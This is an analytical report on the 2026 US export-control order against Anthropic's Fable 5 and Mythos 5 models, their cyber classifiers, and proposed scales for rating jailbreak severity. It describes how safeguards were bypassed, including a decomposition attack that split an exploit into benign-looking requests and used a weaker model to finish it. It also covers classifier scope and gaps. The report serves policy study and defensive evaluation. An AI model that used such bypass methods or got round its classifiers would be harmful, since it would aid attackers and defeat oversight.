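A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). If true, this would greatly weaken the charge of recklessness, but it comes from one anonymous source on Anthropic's side. In its own statement, Anthropic said only that the US government had helped red-team the safeguards.

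Anthropic's broader objection was that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak, so a rule that one such jailbreak justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This follows if the rule covers any jailbreak of any model, but officials might have had a narrower rule in mind. Under that rule, a jailbreak would justify a recall only if the underlying model was unusually dangerous, which would exclude most models. Lutnick's letter stated neither rule, so other developers could not know what would get their own models recalled.

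The order also came during a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. These facts do not prove that the order was retaliation, but they make the missing technical explanation harder to excuse.

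### An export licence for using a model

The Commerce Department can control exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it has no general power to license AI models. The export regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, also cover "deemed exports": when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Foreign persons include a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa, but not U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

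Lutnick's letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, in a section of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The second lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for an item because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get it. BIS can do this in a private "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

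Exported chips leave the country, but Fable 5's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on the server when somebody abroad uses it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

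Commerce could reply that access gives away more than a few answers, because a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds a close parallel in the existing rules that goes against Commerce. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the machine-readable version, yet the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable version. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing that version a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either.

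Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could treat the model's answers as the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. This theory fits the government's concern better than the others, but not the letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular outputs. A control on the weights alone would have been the easiest to defend in court, but it would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

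The order's reach is another weak point. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking ability give some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but says that using this fear to restrict every foreign person in every country is unprecedented. Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The two analyses that drew on the letter's text were more sceptical.

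The order also came ten days after Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* says the White House "disclaimed any mandatory licensing" in the executive order. The two orders can legally coexist because an executive order cannot repeal the 2018 Act, on which Lutnick relied. But a developer that read the executive order in early June would have concluded that it could launch without permission. Within two weeks, Anthropic needed permission to let foreign users such as Canadians use its chatbot.

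### The talks and the partial release

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order, mostly by video. On Monday 15 June they went to the Commerce Department in Washington for a meeting that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined, but it did not end the ban. Lutnick held regular calls with the company, and Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown later met him and other senior officials. People who spoke to Wingrove and Metz of Bloomberg said that chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped to reduce friction. They also said that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the security concerns. It remained unclear what that required.

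On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Anthropic's partner programme earlier in June.

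Fable 5 stayed restricted. It was for the general public, so its protection depended on the classifiers that Amazon had bypassed. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, but Commerce had a list of everyone who would get it. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Because that model has weaker classifiers, he probably meant control over who had access.

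### The terms of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says that it did so "working closely with the government" and that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

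In the letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about any malicious activity, and "work diligently" with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models" (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The commitment on future releases is the most far-reaching and the vaguest, and could mean anything from giving advance notice of a launch to waiting for the government's consent.

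Anthropic published its own, more specific list of four commitments on the same day.

- Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's engineers will work alongside them.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and hand over the new safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them.
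- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The first two commitments extend work Anthropic was already doing with CAISI. The company calls the standard in the last one voluntary, but its cooperation was no longer entirely voluntary. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the Reuters report *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Under the first condition, he could restore this export control even if Anthropic kept every commitment.

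### Whether the government approved a safeguard

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". CyberScoop likewise describes an agreement with Commerce to deploy the models with new guardrails and classifiers. Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 to foreigners until Lutnick agreed, and he agreed after the company had changed the classifier. In practice he approved a release, and the new classifier was very likely one of his conditions.

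To approve a safeguard, an official would normally identify it, test it against a stated requirement, and record that it passed, so that the next developer would know what to build. Lutnick does not mention a classifier or a detection rate in the published passages of his letter. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and measures performance against one known technique. It is also unclear whether officials asked for this fix or accepted what Anthropic offered.

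CAISI tested the safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it reflects well on the new classifier but raises doubts about the order, because the government's own testers also thought highly of the old safeguards, which supposedly made the order necessary. The officials' best answer is that a strong system can still have one gap worth closing. That would justify asking for a patch, but whether it justified taking the model away from everyone for nearly three weeks depends on what the bypass could do on harder tasks, and neither side's evidence settles that.

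Just Security urged Commerce to publish what threat it was addressing, what a developer must do to remove that threat, and whether other models might face the same treatment. Without those answers, other companies know that the government objected to this bypass, but not how good their own classifiers have to be.

### The lawsuit and questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The US company had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked the court to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that Fable 5's answers might count as "informational materials", which a separate law on economic emergencies protects from government restrictions. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The withdrawal may have left the judge with no order to vacate, and so no reason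 to decide whether using a model is an export.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the restriction. They wanted answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick readmitted the first users of Mythos 5.

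At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Amazon's call came less than a day before the letter, so either CAISI assessed the bypass very quickly or the government relied partly on earlier work. Kessler did not say which. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion, unless CAISI rated the model's hacking ability as dangerous and its safeguards as strong.

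Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy help review applications for export licences, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their sign-off. But the section of the 2018 Act that Lutnick cited has its own process for interagency review and public notice, and the four House members had asked on what basis Commerce had bypassed it.

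Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order.

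## What the Fable 5 classifiers block and what the negotiated change cost

After Fable 5 became publicly available again in July, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity requests it wants the model's classifiers to block or allow. The list, which Anthropic wrote itself, is the closest thing to a written specification of a safeguard in the Fable 5 case.

### Four categories of request

Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

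| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water plant; moving stolen data to an attacker's server | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission); writing exploits; finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
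| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; analysing logs after an attack | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Prohibited requests help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk requests are part of a security professional's ordinary work, but an attacker might phrase them identically, and a classifier can't tell from the text who is asking or who authorized the work. Anthropic therefore blocks both categories and lets verified professionals apply for versions of its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber restrictions.

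The classifiers only roughly separate harmful activity from legitimate work. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. It also leaves some harmful activities out of these classifiers' scope, including fraud without malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though separate classifiers block some of them.

The list gives regulators a scope and an intended response to each kind of request. It does not set a minimum detection rate or a limit on wrongly blocked debugging sessions, and it includes no test prompts. A regulator who adopted the table above as law would therefore have no grounds to fail a developer whose classifier missed a third of ransomware requests. Anthropic also reserves the right to change the list.

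### Flaws that other models can also find

Finding software flaws appears in both of the middle categories. If many available models could find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, because one more model gives attackers little extra help and the software's owner gets a chance to fix the flaw. If only Fable 5 or a top human expert could find it, Anthropic wants the classifiers to block the search. Anthropic places exploits in the high-risk category whether or not other models can write them.

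Amazon's June report therefore covers both low-risk and high-risk activity. Finding the flaws was low-risk because weaker models could find them too, but writing exploits counts as high-risk. Anthropic called the bypass a "borderline case". Other models could write the same exploit code, which is a good argument that the harm was small. It is a weaker argument that the classifiers had worked as intended, since under the list they should probably have blocked the exploit. Anthropic published the list only after the dispute, so outsiders could not have checked this in June.

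The line also moves over time, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a model that found it then would have helped an attacker. Every scanner detects it today, so a model that found it now would add nothing.

Anthropic released Opus 5 to the public in late July 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported that it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. In a later run of Anthropic's test on open-source projects, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 80.0%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5. Mythos 5 got the top exploitation score 13 times and Opus 5 got it 4 times. The similar rates of finding flaws suggest that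 few flaws remained that only a Mythos-class model could find, though they do not prove that the two models find the same ones.

I see two difficulties here for anyone who wants to turn this rule into a regulation.

 

A company or regulator applying the rule must track what every developer releases. Once one developer's model lets the public search for a certain kind of flaw, that search counts as widely available, and other developers may allow it too. If the model is open-weight, nobody can reverse this. A regulator who copied the rule would in effect let the least cautious developer decide what the others may allow.

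The classifier also has to act before anyone knows what flaws a file contains, and a request to check the file looks the same whether it contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for ten years. From Opus 5 onwards, Anthropic used a rule that is easier to apply. Anyone may search for flaws in source code, but the classifiers block searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that this rule also blocks people who scan binaries for innocent reasons.

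### What happens when a classifier fires

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, though the model answered it normally soon afterwards. The biology classifier caused the downgrade, and Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

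After a cyber classifier moves a request to Opus 4.8, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so users can lose access to Fable 5 because of text they did not write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that developers who use the API must set up this fallback themselves.

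The fallback makes the model much less capable at hacking, for attackers and honest penetration testers alike. ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, has 16 milestones. Mythos 5 reached 10.75 of them on average and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56, about half as many, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 had usually done some of the work before the flag.

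### The new classifier and the 99% figure

Anthropic says the classifier it trained during the talks blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

A classifier trained to stop a particular attack should do well against that attack, and the figure doesn't show how it would do against a different one. Anthropic's announcement also omits most of what a tester would need to interpret the result:

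- how many attempts Anthropic made
- whether it used Amazon's own prompts, reworded versions or both, and whether any of them were in the training data
- whether the attacker could try again after a block
- how often the old classifier had blocked the same prompts.

The number of attempts matters because some evidently got through. Even if only one had got through, Anthropic would have needed about 475 independent attempts to show with 95% confidence that the true block rate was above 99%.

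Anthropic had disclosed more at launch. SC Media reports a test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns and could rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that most of the tasks were simple. This test was much harder than the one that produced a failure rate below 1%, so its result is more informative even though the rate is higher.

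Anthropic also cites CAISI's verdict that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* attributed this verdict to tests of the new safeguards, under a heading that called them US-approved. But Anthropic applied the verdict to both versions of the safeguards without comparing them, so the verdict is not evidence that the change was an improvement.

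The fallback to Opus 4.8 further limits how much the change could improve security. When the new classifier blocks a request like those in Amazon's report, it sends the user to Opus 4.8, which can do the same task unless its own safeguards block it. The security benefit therefore has to come from blocking any harder tasks that the technique might have unlocked.

After the change, the classifier blocked more requests from legitimate users during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging as benign, so the stricter classifier interfered with work that the company never intended to block. The announcement does not give a false-positive rate for either version.

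The closest published figure, given at launch, is that under 5% of sessions involve a fallback. As The Hacker News (2026) notes, this includes justified blocks, so it is an upper bound on disruption, not a false-positive rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief read it as a false-positive rate and complained that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards significantly more often than that in testing. The launch figure and the practitioner's test results could both be accurate. If one session in 25 concerned security and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate would be only 4%, and most customers would hardly notice even though a security team would find the model almost useless.

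### How long the stricter setting lasted

The strict rule on finding flaws lasted about two months in Anthropic's top public model. Opus 5 had the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5 except that it allowed searches for flaws in source code. Anthropic's reason, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, was that finding bugs is a core part of developing secure software. On 1 September, Anthropic made the same exception in Fable 5.1.

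Much of what Amazon's researchers could get only through a bypass in June is therefore probably now available on request. When the security company Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 with automated tools, the model identified known flaws in single files of code and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic says that its current policy permits this and that none of the outputs was a working exploit. It is unclear whether the code in Amazon's report would count as a permitted demonstration or a working exploit.

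Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* credits the US government with helping to develop an access programme for biologists but mentions no government role in relaxing the cyber rule. Officials may have agreed to the change privately. Anthropic had also narrowed its biology classifier in August, so it may have planned from the start to relax both safeguards.

The size of the change is unclear. The announcement claims "60% fewer false positives" in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in another. These are different quantities. If 40 of every 100 interventions had been searches of source code, allowing those searches would cut interventions by 40% without making the classifier more accurate. The baseline is also unclear, because the system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", which could mean the classifier of 9 June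 or the stricter one of 1 July.

Anthropic's test on defensive work is more useful. The company sampled cyber-related conversations with two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. Anthropic deliberately kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

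The looser rule did not noticeably weaken the defences in Anthropic's tests, where Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests. However, in four sessions its testers obtained an exploit by splitting the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational and using a weaker model to complete the attack. Anthropic's policy allowed each of those requests on its own, so a more accurate classifier applying the same four categories would have allowed them too.

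Other restrictions remained in October. Fable 5.1 still passed requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled binaries to a fallback model, and Anthropic told users to "expect high fallback rates" in cybersecurity. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model answers, because those classifiers have its lowest false-positive rates. It does not charge for requests that its cyber classifiers block, which suggests that those have higher false-positive rates.

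## Common scales for rating how serious a jailbreak is

When Anthropic and the Commerce Department argued over Amazon's report in June, they had no agreed rule for how serious a jailbreak must be before someone has to act on it. Determined testers find a jailbreak in nearly every model, so the existence of one can't be enough to require action. Just after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a draft severity scale so that developers and governments could discuss the risk of each jailbreak in the same terms. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a similar scale.

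A common scale would be useful to developers even if they never dealt with a government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* warns that companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, and may spend limited resources patching minor jailbreaks before dangerous ones.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

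- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it. The score falls if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to tell which.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
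- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense if the scores work like logarithms, and Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". For example, if each extra point tripled the danger, two extra points would multiply it by nine.

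But a simple sum would overrate some harmless jailbreaks. A well-known prompt that lets any novice get a model to recite dozens of attacks from beginners' tutorials would score highly for breadth, weaponisation and discoverability, even though attackers could read the tutorials themselves. Anthropic therefore ends the scoring at CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives one of Anthropic's examples of this, an SQL injection (an attack on a website's database) that common tutorials already teach. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

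An assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones. The ban on lowering the level is useful because a developer rating its own product would usually prefer a lower rating. But the developer can still choose low scores at the start, and a zero for capability gain makes the other three axes irrelevant.

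### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, version 1.0, also covers only cyber jailbreaks and uses nearly the same four components. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* describes how to score each component from 0 to 3.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About what the model could do without safeguards |
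| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a very large computing budget, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

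The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The assessor combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other components.

Two invented jailbreaks illustrate why the Forum might want this. The first scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three measures, totaling 10. The second scores 3 for capability gain, 3 for scope, and 1 each for deployment and discovery, totaling 8. A simple sum would rank the first higher, even though it gives attackers only slightly more than they already had and the second gives skilled attackers the model's full hacking ability. A ceiling based on capability gain would limit the first jailbreak's rating, and a floor would stop the second's from falling too low.

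On the capability-gain scale, Amazon's bypass would score 0 by Anthropic's account in June and presumably close to 3, near the top, by the officials' account. The framework wouldn't have settled this disagreement without tests on harder tasks, but it would have made the need for those tests clear to both sides.

A jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps take down a website by flooding it with traffic. The capability gain is zero because attackers can already buy that service on the black market. The Forum still expects developers to handle such cases through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

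The Frontier Model Forum calls the framework preliminary and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. It plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. If assessors disagree by a whole level, a government and a developer could both apply the framework honestly and still disagree about what to do.

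### Log4Shell in December 2021 and today

Anthropic also rates jailbreaks that reveal Log4Shell, the logging-software flaw, before and after scanners could detect it. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw by reading the software's code. The technique works only on this flaw, takes some skill to use, and required a very large computing budget to discover.

On Anthropic's scale, the Log4Shell jailbreak would score high on capability gain in December 2021 but 0 on breadth, because the technique works on only one vulnerability. The total might therefore be modest, even though the flaw was extremely dangerous. The assessor can raise the level in such cases, and Anthropic's example of a reason to do so is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

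The Forum's scores might look like these illustrative ones, assuming that the jailbroken model finds the flaw as well as one without safeguards would.

| Component | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row changes, although the model gives the same answer on both dates. Because of the floor and ceiling, this alone should change the overall rating a lot.

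A developer could therefore leave a jailbreak unfixed for a year and its rating could fall as other tools improve. That may be reasonable if the danger has fallen. But the rating could also rise if the developer puts a more capable model behind the same classifier and the old technique still works. A rating is a poor guide to the risk months later unless it includes a date and a model version, and somebody rechecks it after major releases.

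### Who measures the capability gain

Both scales depend on a comparison with what attackers can already do, but there is no standard way to make that comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that companies might need to harmonise their practices.

The hardest choice is probably whether to count other companies' jailbroken models as existing tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, describes a test of the same attacks on four frontier models, which found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. Suppose someone then finds a jailbreak in one of the strong models. If a weak model can do the same hacking tasks once jailbroken, an assessor who counts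 it would give the new jailbreak a capability gain of zero, while one who counts only what models do with their safeguards working might give it a 3.

There are good arguments for both choices. Attackers don't care whether a tool's developer meant them to have it, so the first assessor gives a better estimate of the extra harm from this jailbreak. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could dismiss its own jailbreaks by pointing to the others', and none would have much reason to improve its safeguards. A government trying to improve safeguards across the industry might therefore prefer the second assessor's baseline, even though it overstates the harm from any one jailbreak.

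Companies currently have a large role in rating jailbreaks of their own models. Anthropic asks researchers to submit Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and reviews the submissions itself. It has relevant expertise and can test the model without its safeguards, which most outsiders can't. But it also lost its best product for nearly three weeks over a jailbreak that it considered minor. It then proposed a scale on which its main argument about that jailbreak, that it added no capability, would be decisive.

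This doesn't make the rule wrong. Amazon, which reported the bypass, contributed to the Forum's framework, where capability gain has a similar role. Amazon isn't neutral, since it invests in Anthropic, but its support suggests that the idea appeals to more companies than Anthropic, which lost the argument in June.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed on 26 June that government agencies assess jailbreaks instead (CNAS, 2026). CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce the attacks and their variants, test them on models from across the industry, and rate their severity. This would address the self-grading problem, and testing on many models would measure capability gain directly. However, the agencies would need access to models without safeguards to apply the top of the Forum's scale. A separate body might still have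 to review their ratings if the government had already taken a public position on a jailbreak, as it did in June.

Assessors can rate only the jailbreaks that somebody reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that laboratories need better channels for outside researchers to report what they find. A researcher who expects a slow reply or a banned account may keep quiet or publish the technique, and a published technique would get the highest score for discoverability.

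### Why the scales may not suit biology

Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, although many of the safeguards that developers and governments have worked on together concern biological and nuclear weapons. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, has a broader scoring system. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* describes seven scoring attributes that the company added in March 2026 for categories of harm the system had not covered, including chemical and biological ones.

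Extending Anthropic's scale to biology would require changing its criteria as well as its examples. Its capability-gain axis gives the most weight to output that helps experts, whereas a major worry in biology is that a model could help a novice do what only experts can do now. The baseline also has different implications in biology. When many tools can find a software flaw, defenders can use them too and patch the flaw. If many models could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a further jailbreak might add little, but defenders would have no equivalent of a patch to protect the population. Rating the jailbreak at zero for that reason would accurately reflect the marginal risk but might still lead a developer to neglect a very serious danger.

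### Comparison with ratings for software flaws

Security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage exploiting it can do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal on CVSS, and argues that AI laboratories have now reached a conclusion that people who manage software vulnerabilities reached years ago.

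The jailbreak scales measure what a technique adds to an attacker's existing options, whereas a CVSS base score describes the flaw itself. Log4Shell's base score has stayed at 10 since December 2021 because an unpatched server is still as easy to break into. On the jailbreak scales, finding the same flaw today would score zero because attackers already know about it. CVSS has optional measures for changing threats and local conditions, but they adjust a base score that anyone can look up.

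Jailbreaks are also harder to reproduce than most software flaws. Researchers can usually test a software flaw on a fixed version of the program, but a developer can change a hosted model's classifier overnight without telling anyone. Kumari also notes in *Explained* that the same kind of prompt can fail once and work the next time. An assessor would therefore need to record how often the jailbreak worked as well as what it produced.

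According to Kumari, Microsoft judges an incident's severity more by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, than by the technique used. This is easier to verify, but it can't help an official decide what to do about a jailbreak that nobody has misused yet, which was the problem in June.

### Attaching deadlines to a level

A regulator could attach duties to the levels, and cybersecurity has precedents. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity ones within 30. CISA also scores incidents to decide which need a federal response first, as CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* describes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have US agencies set hazard levels for AI, with required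 safeguards at each level, much as the Energy Department categorises nuclear hazards. Those levels would apply to models, so the government would still need a separate rule for jailbreaks.

For example, a regulator might require developers to report a CJS-3 jailbreak within three days and contain a CJS-4 one within 24 hours. That would have given Anthropic and Commerce a much clearer procedure in June than a phone call and a letter. Such a rule would also give developers a strong reason to keep ratings down. A company might willingly raise a jailbreak's rating from medium to high when that only moves it up an internal list, but not when it could force the company to take a product offline. The regulator would therefore probably need an independent assessor, or at least the right to challenge a developer's scores.

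Deadlines would be hardest to meet for the worst jailbreaks. One of Anthropic's reasons for raising a jailbreak's level is that the developer has no near-term fix, so a jailbreak could get the shortest deadline because nobody can repair it quickly. A workable rule would therefore require containment first, such as banning accounts, setting a stricter classifier threshold or limiting access to vetted users, and allow more time for a permanent repair. The regulator would also have to decide how many legitimate requests a developer may block in the meantime, and neither scale accounts for these blocked requests.

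## Federal review before release in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a federal scheme for examining frontier models before release. He issued it on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 offline. The scheme begins by measuring how good a model is at hacking, whereas Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum rate jailbreaks.

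Officials can infer from a high hacking score that a model needs strong safeguards, but not whether its existing safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI took two large releases, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, through some version of the review. Officials asked the company to limit initial access to GPT-5.6. There is no public evidence that they asked it to change either model's classifiers or training.

### What the order sets up

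Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a test and a procedure. The test is a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA.

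The procedure is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

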